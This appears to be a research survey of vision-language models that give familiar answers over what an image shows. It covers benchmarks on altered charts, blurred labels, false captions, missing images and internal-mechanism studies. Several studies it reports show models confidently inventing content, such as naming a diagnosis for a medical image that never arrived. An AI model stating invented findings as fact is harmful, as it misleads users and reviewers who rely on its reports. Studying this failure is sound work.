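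The developers also ran the test in reverse. They asked models to alter the data, then secretly undid the change so that the plot showed the original relationship. The models reliably noted that the data in the plot looked unaltered. Posit had expected a model's knowledge of its own action to create an even stronger prior. But with a familiar data set, the plot agrees with what the model learned in training and contradicts only what it has just done. The result shows that models can overcome an expectation from the conversation, but it is weaker evidence about expectations from training.

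Posit says it became somewhat less concerned that models had memorised bluffbench when the original trick also failed to fool them in new settings. A model that had learned only the format of the published test would have had fewer cues to recognise in a long session with ordinary requests. The models may still have a more general wariness of altered data, which might even be useful.

### Scores from October 2026

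The newest results come from Posit (2026), in an article that promotes Posit Assistant, its own data-analysis agent. Altman and Couch ran two newer models on bluffbench2, each in three setups:

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Posit Assistant | 42% | 17% |
| Model developer's coding agent, with a persistent R session | 38% | 9% |
| Model developer's coding agent, running R through scripts | 42% | 12% |

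The developers' agents are Claude Code for the Claude model and Codex for the GPT model. Sonnet 5.5 reached 42% in both Claude Code and Posit Assistant, so Posit's software does not explain the model's lead over the best July score. The July tests used different agent software, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of bluffbench2, but a rise from 16% to about 40% in three months is large.

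GPT-6.1 Sol did no better than the best models had done in July, although it is a strong programmer. On 34 software tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, it completed 25 in Posit Assistant and 27 in Codex. Sonnet 5.5 completed 24 in Posit Assistant and 17 in Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol was at least as good at programming as Sonnet 5.5 but noticed far fewer faults in plots, so a team choosing an agent by its coding scores could easily pick the one that misses more faults.

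Posit has a commercial interest in these results. It designed its assistant to run a little code at a time and return control to the user, and low scores for more independent agents support that design. It also advertises that moving from Codex to Posit Assistant raised scores by 44%, which is a rise from about 12% to 17%. In June, Posit reported that its assistant did better than the basic bluffbench setup on the invented data for three of four model configurations, but the software that assembles the assistant's instructions is not open source.

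There are also reasons to trust the main findings. Posit published the code for bluffbench and complete logs of the October runs, and it reported the steep rise in scores even though this weakened its original warning. In a separate study of falsified charts, Lee and colleagues also found that restoring real names made models abandon what a chart showed. The larger gap in the evidence is that Posit gives no measured human scores for either bluffbench or bluffbench2. It estimates that any data scientist would score near 100% on the first and that only an attentive one would do very well on the second.

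### When ordinary charts change

The conflicts in Bluffbench are deliberately extreme. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader set of charts to test whether a model that has read a chart correctly can still do so when the data change. The set has 321 charts from three existing benchmarks, with 440 questions. ChartQA contains mostly conventional charts, CharXiv contains scientific figures, and ChartMuseum contains more varied designs, including maps, timelines and infographics.

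A model converted each chart into data and drawing code, and people reviewed the difficult cases. The researchers then redrew each chart with its original data as a control and made ten versions with new data. They kept the questions the same wherever possible and used code to calculate the correct answers from the new numbers.

On ChartMuseum, nine proprietary models averaged 56.7% on the original charts, 57.1% on the redrawn ones and 44.7% on those with new data. The drop is about a fifth of the original score, and redrawing alone does not explain it. On ChartQA, the average fell only from 91.6% to 88.6%, and on CharXiv it rose from 59.2% to 61.6%.

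The wrong answers are more informative than the averages. If a model relies on memory of the original chart, it should repeat its old answer after the data change. The table covers only cases where a proprietary model had answered the original correctly:

| Source of charts | Correct on new data | Repeated the old answer, now wrong | Gave a new wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
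| CharXiv | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |

Repeated answers made up about 22% of the errors on each of the two harder sets, so most failures on these charts look like ordinary misreading. In CounterCount, by comparison, the familiar number accounted for 77% of the errors on altered images.

Even the 22% may overstate the role of memory, since a model can repeat an answer by chance or because the new chart looks much like the old one. Still, Jiang and colleagues found some signs of reuse. In one chart, coloured bands show the ages at which a person does various activities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named watching television as the longest of the "time wasters". After the bands were changed, it gave the same answer, with reasons that fitted the original chart better than the new one. Another model scored how much three leading models reused claims from their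 original explanations, and gave 86 to 89 out of 100 when they repeated an old answer, compared with 58 to 66 when they gave a new wrong one. Jiang and colleagues say that this is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it.

A further control tested whether models still answered correctly when a chart was redrawn with the same data. The 15 models in the study, six of them open, gave 959 correct answers to the original ChartMuseum questions. On the redrawn charts, the same models got 215 of those questions (22%) wrong. They failed on about 49% of the versions with new data, so unstable chart reading could account for nearly half of those failures.

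These results do not contradict bluffbench, because the new data in Chartographer did not have to violate a strong expectation, and a model might not have guessed the original answer in advance. They do show that a wrong description of a chart should not count as prior override merely because the data are new to the model. Models did best when the answer was available as printed text and worse when they had to judge the marks themselves, which is necessary to see that a trend has reversed.

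### Failures that owe nothing to expectation

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) used plots that gave models almost nothing to expect. The 768 generated scatter plots had no subject or expected trend, and each showed between 1 and 16 coloured shapes at chosen or random positions on a small grid. The models had to report the number of points, the position of a point, the distance between two points, the highest or lowest point, or the average position.

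Three small open models, Llama 3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, averaged 55%, 56% and 69% accuracy. All three counted a single point correctly every time and failed every time with 16 points, a decline that no prior about the subject can explain.

To find where the information was lost, Tartaglini and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a fact from the numbers inside a model. Probes recovered the position of every point from each model's visual encoder with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was lower in the language model, with a sharp and lasting drop in LLaVA-OneVision and a much smaller one in InternVL3. The encoders had therefore registered the points, but their positions were less accessible in the language models. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model.

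Behavioural tests supported this. When the researchers gave the models the correct coordinates as text, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did substantially better on the basic questions. InternVL3, which already listed coordinates almost perfectly, performed about the same.

The same help, supplying the correct coordinates, lowered accuracy on all four tasks that involved a whole pattern. In these tasks, the models looked at plots of 16 to 128 points and had to judge the strength of a correlation, assign a point to a cluster, identify the type of curve or find an outlier. Replacing a plot with a list of numbers therefore does not always help, at least for small models. Extra training on up to 100,000 examples raised the models' scores by 19 to 24 points, but the best score was still only 86%.

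These models are much weaker than the ones that now lead bluffbench, so their error rates do not apply to those models. The handoff failure still matters for interpreting other studies. The encoder has the detail, so this is not a resolution failure, and there is no expected answer to replace it, so it is not a prior override either. The failure also weakens one argument for override in the tests with altered animals, where Vo and colleagues' classifier recovered leg counts that the models got wrong. The scatter plots produced a similar gap without any familiar answer, so a gap between what the encoder registers and what the model reports cannot by itself show that expectation caused the error.

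## Experiments with scientific figures, false captions and missing images

The altered photographs and bluffbench's plots all contain the correct answer, but a figure in a real paper may not. A label may be too blurred to read, the caption may be false, or the image may never reach the model. A careful reader would report the problem instead of answering as if there were none.

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested whether models rely on prior expectations when a scientific figure is missing or its caption is false. Their benchmark, SciFigBench, has 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 papers on the preprint server arXiv. Eight models described the figures, and GPT-4o graded each description against one written by trained annotators. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed similarly, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100 on the descriptions,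 and 78.4% and 81.0% on questions that required counting, calculating or comparing.

### Labels that no one can read

SciFigBench adds three measures of behaviour. Admittance is how often a model acknowledges that it can't read something no reader could work out. Resistance is how well it rejects false statements about a figure. Inductance is how often it is right when it fills in a hidden label that can be inferred from the rest of the figure, such as one number on an evenly spaced axis.

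Oamen and colleagues blurred the category label "Academic Funding" in a chart and asked GPT-5.2 about it without mentioning the change. The model answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart, and expressed no doubt.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged an unreadable label when asked about it | 8% | 71% |
| Acknowledged it in a general description | 23% | 59% |
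| Correct when filling in a label it could infer | 59% | 66% |
| Resistance to false captions (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Resistance to false premises in questions (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.91 |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer for 96% of the 228 unreadable labels. This overlaps with the 8% of replies that acknowledged the problem, because a reply can say that a label is blurred and then guess it. Gemini was the only one of the eight models to acknowledge the problem more than 19% of the time. Across the models, only 5 to 14% of the specific answers were correct, so the blurring had removed nearly all the useful information.

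GPT-5.2 was less likely to acknowledge a blurred label when asked a direct question than when asked for a general description, while Gemini was more likely to. Oamen and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful pushes them towards definite answers, but they did not test this.

The inductance scores include only the cases in which a model answered, so they don't show how often Gemini's caution led it to decline when it could have worked out the label.

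### False captions and false premises

For 100 of the figures, Oamen and colleagues rewrote the caption so that about 70% of it stayed true and two or three claims became false. A false claim might give a value 20 to 40% away from the real one, or reverse which of two methods did better. The resistance score is the share of false claims on which the model's description followed the figure, among those the description addressed.

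On caption resistance, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.89, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.74, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.05. GPT-5.2 usually answered from the figure rather than the false caption, but it almost always invented the missing content when part of a figure was unreadable. Inventing missing content and relying on false context are therefore separate faults, and a test for one can miss the other. The two still tend to occur together, since the eight models' rankings on admittance and caption resistance had a correlation of 0.86. GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a model with only one of the faults.

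The general quality score barely reflects the effect of false captions. Phi-4 scored 61.7 with a partly false caption and 59.5 with no caption, even though it followed the caption on 95% of the false claims it addressed. The true parts of the caption apparently helped its score more than the false parts hurt it.

A question can also contain a false statement. One question asked for a comparison of two methods and stated that one of them made about 20 errors, when the figure showed 14. GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 on questions with a false number and 0.77 on questions about chart elements that did not exist, while Gemini scored 0.91 and 0.88.

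GPT-5.2 did much better, scoring 0.92, when a question asked for information that the chart had never contained, such as a test of statistical significance. The instructions may explain part of the difference from its results on blurred labels. The prompt for the questions about missing information included an instruction to state clearly when something was not in the figure, and the prompt for blurred labels did not. The 96% for blurred labels therefore describes GPT-5.2's default behavior, and the model might do better with the same instruction.

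### How reliable the grades are

GPT-4o graded all these behaviours, but people checked only its grades for general descriptions. They scored 120 descriptions from four models, which did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the human graders, but its scores were 15 points lower on average and 25.6 points lower for GPT-5.2.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the main results. The human graders could not give more than 100, so GPT-4o's average score for GPT-5.2 in this sample was at most 74.4, far below the 91.6 it gave across the full benchmark. The sample or the scoring must have differed from those in the main results.

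In the check, people found invented content in 30 of the descriptions, but GPT-4o flagged it in only two of those. GPT-5.2 and Gemini may therefore differ in how much they invent, even though their quality scores are similar.

Grading the answers about blurred labels is easier, because GPT-4o had the correct label and only had to decide whether the reply expressed doubt and whether it gave a specific answer. The gap between 8% and 71% is so large that it would probably remain even if a fair number of the grades were wrong, but a human check would make the result more reliable.

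### Images that never arrived

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case of missing evidence, in which a model receives a question about an image but no image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote a set of 200 questions called Phantom-0, with ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide." They sent each question as plain text to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

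On average, the models described the non-existent images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. When Asadi and colleagues added a common type of evaluation instruction, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models gave unsupported answers 90 to 100% of the time. The instruction was meant to keep a model's attention on the image, but it seems to have misled the models by implying that there was one.

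GPT-5 graded the replies, counting as an error any reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models made this error less often in their consumer apps than through their APIs, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the rate in the apps to a similar level.

In the medical test, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, although none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five image types: skin moles, ECGs, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common individual results, but for every image type the model named a disease more often than it gave either of these answers. The common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

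These results cannot show how often Gemini 3 Pro would invent a diagnosis without the false line, but they do illustrate a realistic failure, in which an upload fails but the software still reports an attachment. They also show that a prior does not always favour the reassuring answer. The model's prior for medical images often favours disease, perhaps because published medical images so often show it. The error can also go the other way, as when GPT-5 reported clear lungs on a chest X-ray that did not exist.

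Newer models still answer without evidence when the prompt leaves them little room to object. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, paired questions with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field or a black rectangle. They told 14 models to answer directly with no explanation. From their results, one can work out how often a model answered when it had no relevant image:

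| Model | Asked for a bare answer | Asked to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

In the second condition, the model had to state whether the image was relevant, unrelated or blank before it could answer. The large drop shows that these models can usually recognise that they lack evidence, but often don't say so unless the task requires them to. Weaker models improved much less. Llama 3.2, for example, still answered about 79% of the time.

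Errors on blank images are the easiest to fix. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that ten models answered 45 to 88% of questions that came with blank or wrong images. Further training cut this to between 3 and 18% and eliminated answers about blank images. However, the models also began refusing some questions they could have answered. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images from the right field, such as another patient's scan.

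### Correct answers without the image

A model can answer correctly without seeing the image, which makes the fault hard to notice. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six well-known image and video benchmarks, but left out the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

That figure overstates the problem because guessing earns points too. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without them, so it kept 67% of its score. Random guessing would score 20%, which means GPT-5.1 was 45.5 points above chance with images and about 24 points above chance without them. By this measure it kept just over half of its score, which is still a lot for a test meant to measure how well models read medical images.

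A model can get a high score on an image benchmark from the wording of the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading VLMs and scored over 10% higher than radiologists did on average. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore no proof that a model can read an X-ray, though the result doesn't show that the leading models use the same clues as the text-only model.

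To remove such questions, Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. The filter is crude, because it would remove about half of all questions even if the three models were guessing independently among five options.

On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, which is below the 20% or more expected from guessing. The filter had kept only questions the model got wrong without the image, so one would expect a score this low if it often gave the same answer after seeing the image. Unusually hard questions or mistakes in the answer key could also have contributed.

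People are poor at spotting which questions need an image. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, collected 12,000 school-level questions in chemistry and biology, and annotators removed those that a person could answer from the text. These are the scores of GPT-5, a model from 2025:

| Subject | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (7,000 questions) | 71.2% | 24.3% |
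| Biology (5,000 questions) | 78.3% | 51.2% |

One biology question shows a diagram of the heart and asks which chamber receives deoxygenated blood from the body. A model can answer this from memory. When a question asks for the name of a drawn molecule, the text offers far fewer clues to the answer, so a chemistry score is better evidence that a model has used the picture.

Kukreja and colleagues also had each model describe the image and then answer from its own description, without the image. All 14 open models in their results did better this way. In chemistry, the largest version of InternVL3 rose from 62.4% to 68.9%, but it scored only 63.6% when it had both the description and the image. The description must have contained useful information that the model failed to use when it also had the image.

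This resembles the failure that Tartaglini and colleagues found with scatter plots, where models lost details between seeing the image and answering, though prior expectations didn't explain the loss. Describing the image first barely improved the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. All three gained exactly 0.8 points in chemistry, which is an odd coincidence and a reason to replicate the result.

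### From missing evidence to contradicted evidence

Prior override requires an image that contradicts what the model expects, so a model that guesses about a missing image is not overriding visible evidence. A model that invents details when it has no image might still describe a clear one accurately, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when a figure contradicted its caption.

Unlike tests with altered images, missing-image tests rule out resolution failure, because there is no detail to overlook and the answer must come from the prior and the prompt. They also measure whether a model reports that it lacks evidence, which a test with a clear image of a five-legged dog cannot do. They reveal less about a model given an image because, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes, its answer alone cannot show whether it relied on that image.

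The two faults also differ in how easily an overseer could catch them. When Asadi and colleagues asked about the missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Comparing the two answers would expose the invention. Models that miscount the legs of a five-legged dog mostly give the same wrong answer, four, so comparing their answers would only add false confidence.

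*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested missing and contradicted evidence on the same objects, using POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. With no image, seven open models scored 50 to 57%, close to chance. With three-quarters of the image blacked out, they scored 76 to 81%, compared with 94 to 98% on intact images. The models were clearly using the picture, but a small part of it was often enough for a correct answer.

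Lan and colleagues then took photographs that did contain the object and covered it with a black box. The models still reported the object as present 44 to 84% of the time. This may be a sensible guess, since a baseball player on a field probably has a glove. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still reported the original object in 27 to 63% of cases.

The expectation behind these errors came at least partly from the picture, as it did with the patterned grids in VLMBias. With no image, the models had little preference for "yes" or "no", but they leaned more towards "yes" when the rest of the scene suggested the object. A general bias towards "yes" therefore does not fully explain the errors.

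Adding "unknown" as a third option helped little. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. But two of those six chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the image. Some models seem more likely to answer "unknown" when an image is visibly damaged than when it is missing.

### Reversed arrows in software diagrams

*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* tests how models read technical diagrams that contradict prior knowledge. Programmers use UML class diagrams to plan software. Boxes stand for types of things, and an arrow from Elephant to Mammal means that Elephant is a kind of Mammal. The researchers reversed the arrow, making Mammal a kind of Elephant, and left the names, layout and question unchanged. Their prompts explained the notation and told models to ignore prior knowledge about the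 names.

Eight open models lost 33.5 percentage points on average when the arrow was reversed. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 98% to 88%, while GPT-5.4 scored about 91% either way. Enlarging the images left the open models' drop almost unchanged, at 33 to 34 points, so poor resolution is an unlikely cause.

A control replaced the names with their initials, so that "Dog" became "D". Only four of the open models both read the names almost perfectly and judged the arrows correctly more than half the time without familiar names. The gap for those four was 32.9 points, nearly the same as for the full group.

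This control does not rule out a general tendency to say "true", even with a score just above 50% on the initials. Such a tendency would also lower scores on the reversed diagrams, because the correct answer in each pair changes from "true" to "false". But the gap ranged from about 8 points for dependency to 51 for inheritance and aggregation (a whole and its parts), and a fixed tendency to say "true" would not easily produce that difference. The researchers attribute it to stronger expectations about some relations, although the open models also read dependency arrows poorly to begin with.

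GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 86% on diagrams with three classes and every arrow reversed, and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell to 65%. The study attributes these drops to the bias returning in harder diagrams. However, it includes no three-class diagrams with every arrow in the expected direction, so the extra boxes and arrows could have caused some or all of the decline.

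## Measurements inside models when image and expectation conflict

A model that gives a wrong answer about a five-legged dog may or may not have detected the fifth leg. Researchers can investigate this in an open model because they can read and change the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Closed models don't allow this, so almost all of the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

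### Tools for looking inside

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from the hidden states of some tokens to those of others. The model picks the first word of its answer from the final hidden state of the last token in the prompt. This token's position is called the answer position. For the image to affect the answer, attention heads have to copy information from the image tokens to that position.

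| Tool | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train a simple classifier to recover a fact, such as a colour, from hidden states | The hidden states contain the fact, though the model may not use it |
| Logit lens | Apply the model's final word-choosing step to an earlier layer | Which answer is ahead at that layer |
| Activation patching | Run the model on two inputs and copy hidden states from one run into the other | The copied states affect the answer |
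| Ablation | Switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average | The answer depends on that component |
| Steering | Add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states | A push in that direction changes the answer |

Probes and the logit lens only read the model. Patching, ablation and steering change it, so they can show what causes an answer.

### Blue strawberries

Many of these studies use Visual CounterFact, a set of altered pictures that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. It has 493 colour conflicts, such as a blue strawberry, and 727 size conflicts, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. For the colour pictures, the researchers chose objects with a well-known colour, found photographs of them on white backgrounds and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. For the size pictures, they paired objects whose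 real sizes differ at least tenfold and made the smaller one look bigger.

They then asked three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, questions about the image ("What color is this strawberry?") and about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?"). In an earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly larger set of pictures, the models named the altered colour 82 to 84% of the time, compared with 82 to 87% for the colour in ordinary pictures, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about four points at most. More often, the image misled the models about general knowledge. When shown a blue strawberry and asked the colour of most strawberries, they were right only 38 to 47% of the time.

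When an object's colour conflicts with expectation, models usually answer with the colour shown in the image. In VLMBias, by contrast, models counted the legs of altered animals correctly about 2% of the time. Studies that use colour can explain how a model settles a conflict, but they contain relatively few cases where expectation overrides the image.

The logit lens showed that the familiar answer tended to lead at first and that the answer supported by the image overtook it in the middle to late layers. This pattern was clearest when the question asked about "most strawberries". In LLaVA-Next, the lead changed at least once on 58% of the colour items, compared with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. When the question asked about "this strawberry", the altered colour was usually well ahead by the middle layers. The earliest readings are the least reliable because training fits the word-choosing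 step only to the final layer.

### The right colour behind a wrong answer

If a model calls a blue banana yellow because it failed to register the blue, its hidden states should contain less evidence of blue than when it answers correctly. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, using ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each item, they measured the distance between the model's hidden states for the altered picture and for the ordinary one.

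The distance was about the same whether the model gave the right colour or the familiar one. The average for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for wrong ones, and six of the ten models showed no statistically detectable difference. Linear probes gave the same result. They separated the colours well by a tenth of the way through each model, and their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the model's right and wrong answers.

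Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one another. A model's success rate had a correlation of 0.847 with the final gap between its scores for the two answers, but only 0.198 with the strength of its encoding. Both correlations are weak evidence. A large average gap in favour of the image goes with a high success rate almost by definition, because the model's answer depends on which score is higher at the end. The 0.198 comes from only seven models, whose hidden states differ greatly in scale. The comparison of right and wrong answers within each model is better evidence that the models encoded the colour even when they answered wrongly.

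Patching showed that the image tokens affect the answer. The researchers gave nine of the models an image of a blue banana and replaced the hidden states at one layer with those from an image of a yellow banana. This changed 60 to 84% of all outputs from the answer that matched the image to the familiar one. Replacing only the image tokens produced most or all of this effect, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of outputs.

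This experiment removed evidence of blue from models that were mostly answering correctly, but did not restore evidence to a model that had answered "yellow". It therefore shows that correct answers depend on the image tokens, but not what goes wrong when expectation overrides the image.

### Legs that a decoder can redraw

Leg counts are a harder test, because models nearly always get them wrong. In the VLMBias study, Vo and colleagues trained a classifier on the visual encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones, and it was 95.26% accurate. A probe on the model's last layer was still 89.08% accurate. The full model gave the familiar count of four 99.43% of the time, so it scored about 50%.

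A classifier trained on both ordinary and edited animals might detect a side effect of the editing instead of the extra leg. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by turning hidden states back into pictures. They trained an image decoder only on ordinary photographs, then gave it the final-layer image tokens three small models had produced from the VLMBias animals. If those tokens had lost the extra leg, a decoder trained on ordinary animals would presumably have drawn the usual number of legs.

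It drew the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of cases, according to two people who counted them. The models themselves answered almost none of the questions correctly. The drawings are strong evidence that the leg count survived in the image tokens, but they don't show that the count reached the answer position.

Models can also fail to use information when there is no familiar answer to replace it, as in the scatter plots of Tartaglini and colleagues. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found another case in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, using diagrams of five lettered shapes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL 8B named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time but its direction only 53.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Probes still recovered the direction from the language model's hidden states at better than chance. Nothing about an arrow between A and B suggests which way it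 should point, so the model can't have been following a prior about the subject.

### Changing the expectation but not the image

An experiment has to change the expectation and keep the image the same to show that expectation causes an error. The VLM-Fix test in *Beyond Perception Errors* does this with 300 finished boards from each of four games. Models identify who won or lost under the usual rules, then judge the same boards with the rules reversed, so that three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe.

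| Wording of the question | Usual rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Invented tags such as KAP and POM | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| The same tags, defined as a favourable or unfavourable outcome | 66.2% | 53.5% |

These averages cover 14 models, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 did much better than most but still fell from 88.0% to 76.4% when the rules changed. Perception can't explain the gap because the boards were identical. The cause appears to be the meaning of winning and losing. A gap of about ten points remained even when the models received the boards as text instead of images. VLM-Fix therefore measures a reasoning habit that can distort a model's answer after it has read the board, rather than a tendency to misreport the board.

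Li and colleagues compared images with text more directly using WhatIfVis, a test of 3,049 altered images, each paired with a sentence stating the same false fact, such as that a desert surrounds the Eiffel Tower. They told six open models to answer only from the image or only from the sentence. The models preferred the altered answer 73.9% of the time when it came as a sentence but 45.7% when it came as an image. When told to ignore the evidence, they did so about equally often in both cases (69.5% and 68.9%). The weakness was therefore specific to following images. But the sentences state the answer outright, so some of the difference must come from the extra work of reading a picture.

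*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same weakness with follow-up questions. One photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, with a caption that leaves the women's sport blank. When models wrongly filled in the word they had preferred without the image, they could still usually confirm that the women were playing soccer, but they correctly denied that the women were playing volleyball only 16 to 30% of the time. Models' tendency to say "yes" would explain only part of this pattern, because the same models answered the volleyball question correctly 53 to 61% of the time when the image had corrected their first guess.

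### A formula for when the image wins

Vankadaru and DuTell tried to predict in which conflicts a model would follow the image instead of its expectation. Their main test used odd pictures from the WHOOPS benchmark, including the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. They kept a picture only if the model preferred the familiar answer without seeing it, which left about 400 conflicts per model. With clear images, the eleven open models gave the answer that matched the image 64 to 82% of the time.

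The researchers then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this formula to each model:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log τ − b × π + c

τ is the clarity of the image. For blur, it equals 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the amount of blur in pixels, so an unblurred image has τ = 1 and log τ = 0. The strength of the prior, π, is how strongly the model preferred the familiar answer without the image, compared with its average over all items. The weights a and b measure how much clarity and prior strength matter to that model, and c sets its starting level.

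For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31. When the image was clear, the model followed it rather than its expectation 73.4% of the time, which is odds of 2.76 to 1, or log-odds of 1.02. A 3-pixel blur gives τ = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, whose natural logarithm is −2.30. Multiplying that by a gives −0.71, which lowers the log-odds to about 0.30 and the rate of following the image to about 57%.

The prior works in the same way. The model's b is 0.22, so raising π by 3 lowers the log-odds by 0.66. That rise makes the odds of the familiar answer without the image about 20 times higher than average. The formula then gives these win rates for the image, treating 73.4% as the rate for an average prior:

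| | Average prior | Much stronger prior |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 73% | 59% |
| Blur of 3 pixels | 57% | 41% |

Blur costs 16 points with an average prior and 18 with a strong one. In log-odds, the two effects simply add up.

The blur has to be measured at the size the model receives, which is 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5. When the researchers blurred the full-size picture instead, the model removed most of the blur by shrinking the image, and the value of a fell to almost zero for three of the models. A user who judges clarity from the original file could therefore badly misjudge how clear the image is when it reaches the model.

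These win rates are averages, and the formula explains only 3 to 10% of the variation between conflicts. When used to rank conflicts by how likely the image was to win, it scored 0.60 to 0.71, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The researchers could change the images shown to three leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and read their answers, but could not measure what happened inside the models. They therefore had to estimate the effect of the prior using prior strengths measured in the open models. The leading models also followed the image less often when it was degraded. When the researchers cropped the images, the models gave the image's answer 83 to 91% of the time if the crop showed the contradicting object, and 30 to 51% of the time if it showed a random area of the same size. So the leading models also rely on the object that breaks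 the expectation, but no one has shown that they resolve the conflict internally in the same way as the open models.

### From the image to the answer

To find where visual evidence reaches the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell made a greyscale copy of each picture to weaken that evidence, then copied hidden states from the greyscale run into the colour run, one group of layers at a time. In the early layers, this lowered the model's preference for the answer the image supported only when the copied states came from the image tokens. In the late layers, copying had most of its effect at the answer position. This shift occurred between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models.

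It came at about the same depth when the image agreed with the prior, so override doesn't seem to need a special mechanism that switches on in a conflict. The evidence arrives by its usual route but sometimes fails to outweigh the familiar answer.

Researchers who study text-only models often patch the hidden state at the last token. But when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced that state, the output switched from the image's answer to the familiar one at most 1% of the time. Changing the last token alone may have done little because most of the evidence was still in the image tokens at the layer they patched.

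A small number of attention heads write much of the image's evidence into the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell ablated the 20 heads in each model that pushed hardest towards the answer the image supported. In seven of the eight architectures they tested, all except Gemma 3, this reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, while ablating random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%.

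Other heads support the answer from memory. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five open models pictures of recoloured objects and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network, had an unusually strong effect on which answer the model gave. Ablating the heads that promoted the chosen answer switched 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour shown, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the colour shown.

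Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a few active heads to answer from memory. They repeated the analysis on WHOOPS pictures, which involve more than colours, and found nearly all the same promoting heads. The effect was smaller there, with 38 to 59% of answers from memory changing. Only 17 to 33 pictures per model qualified for the test.

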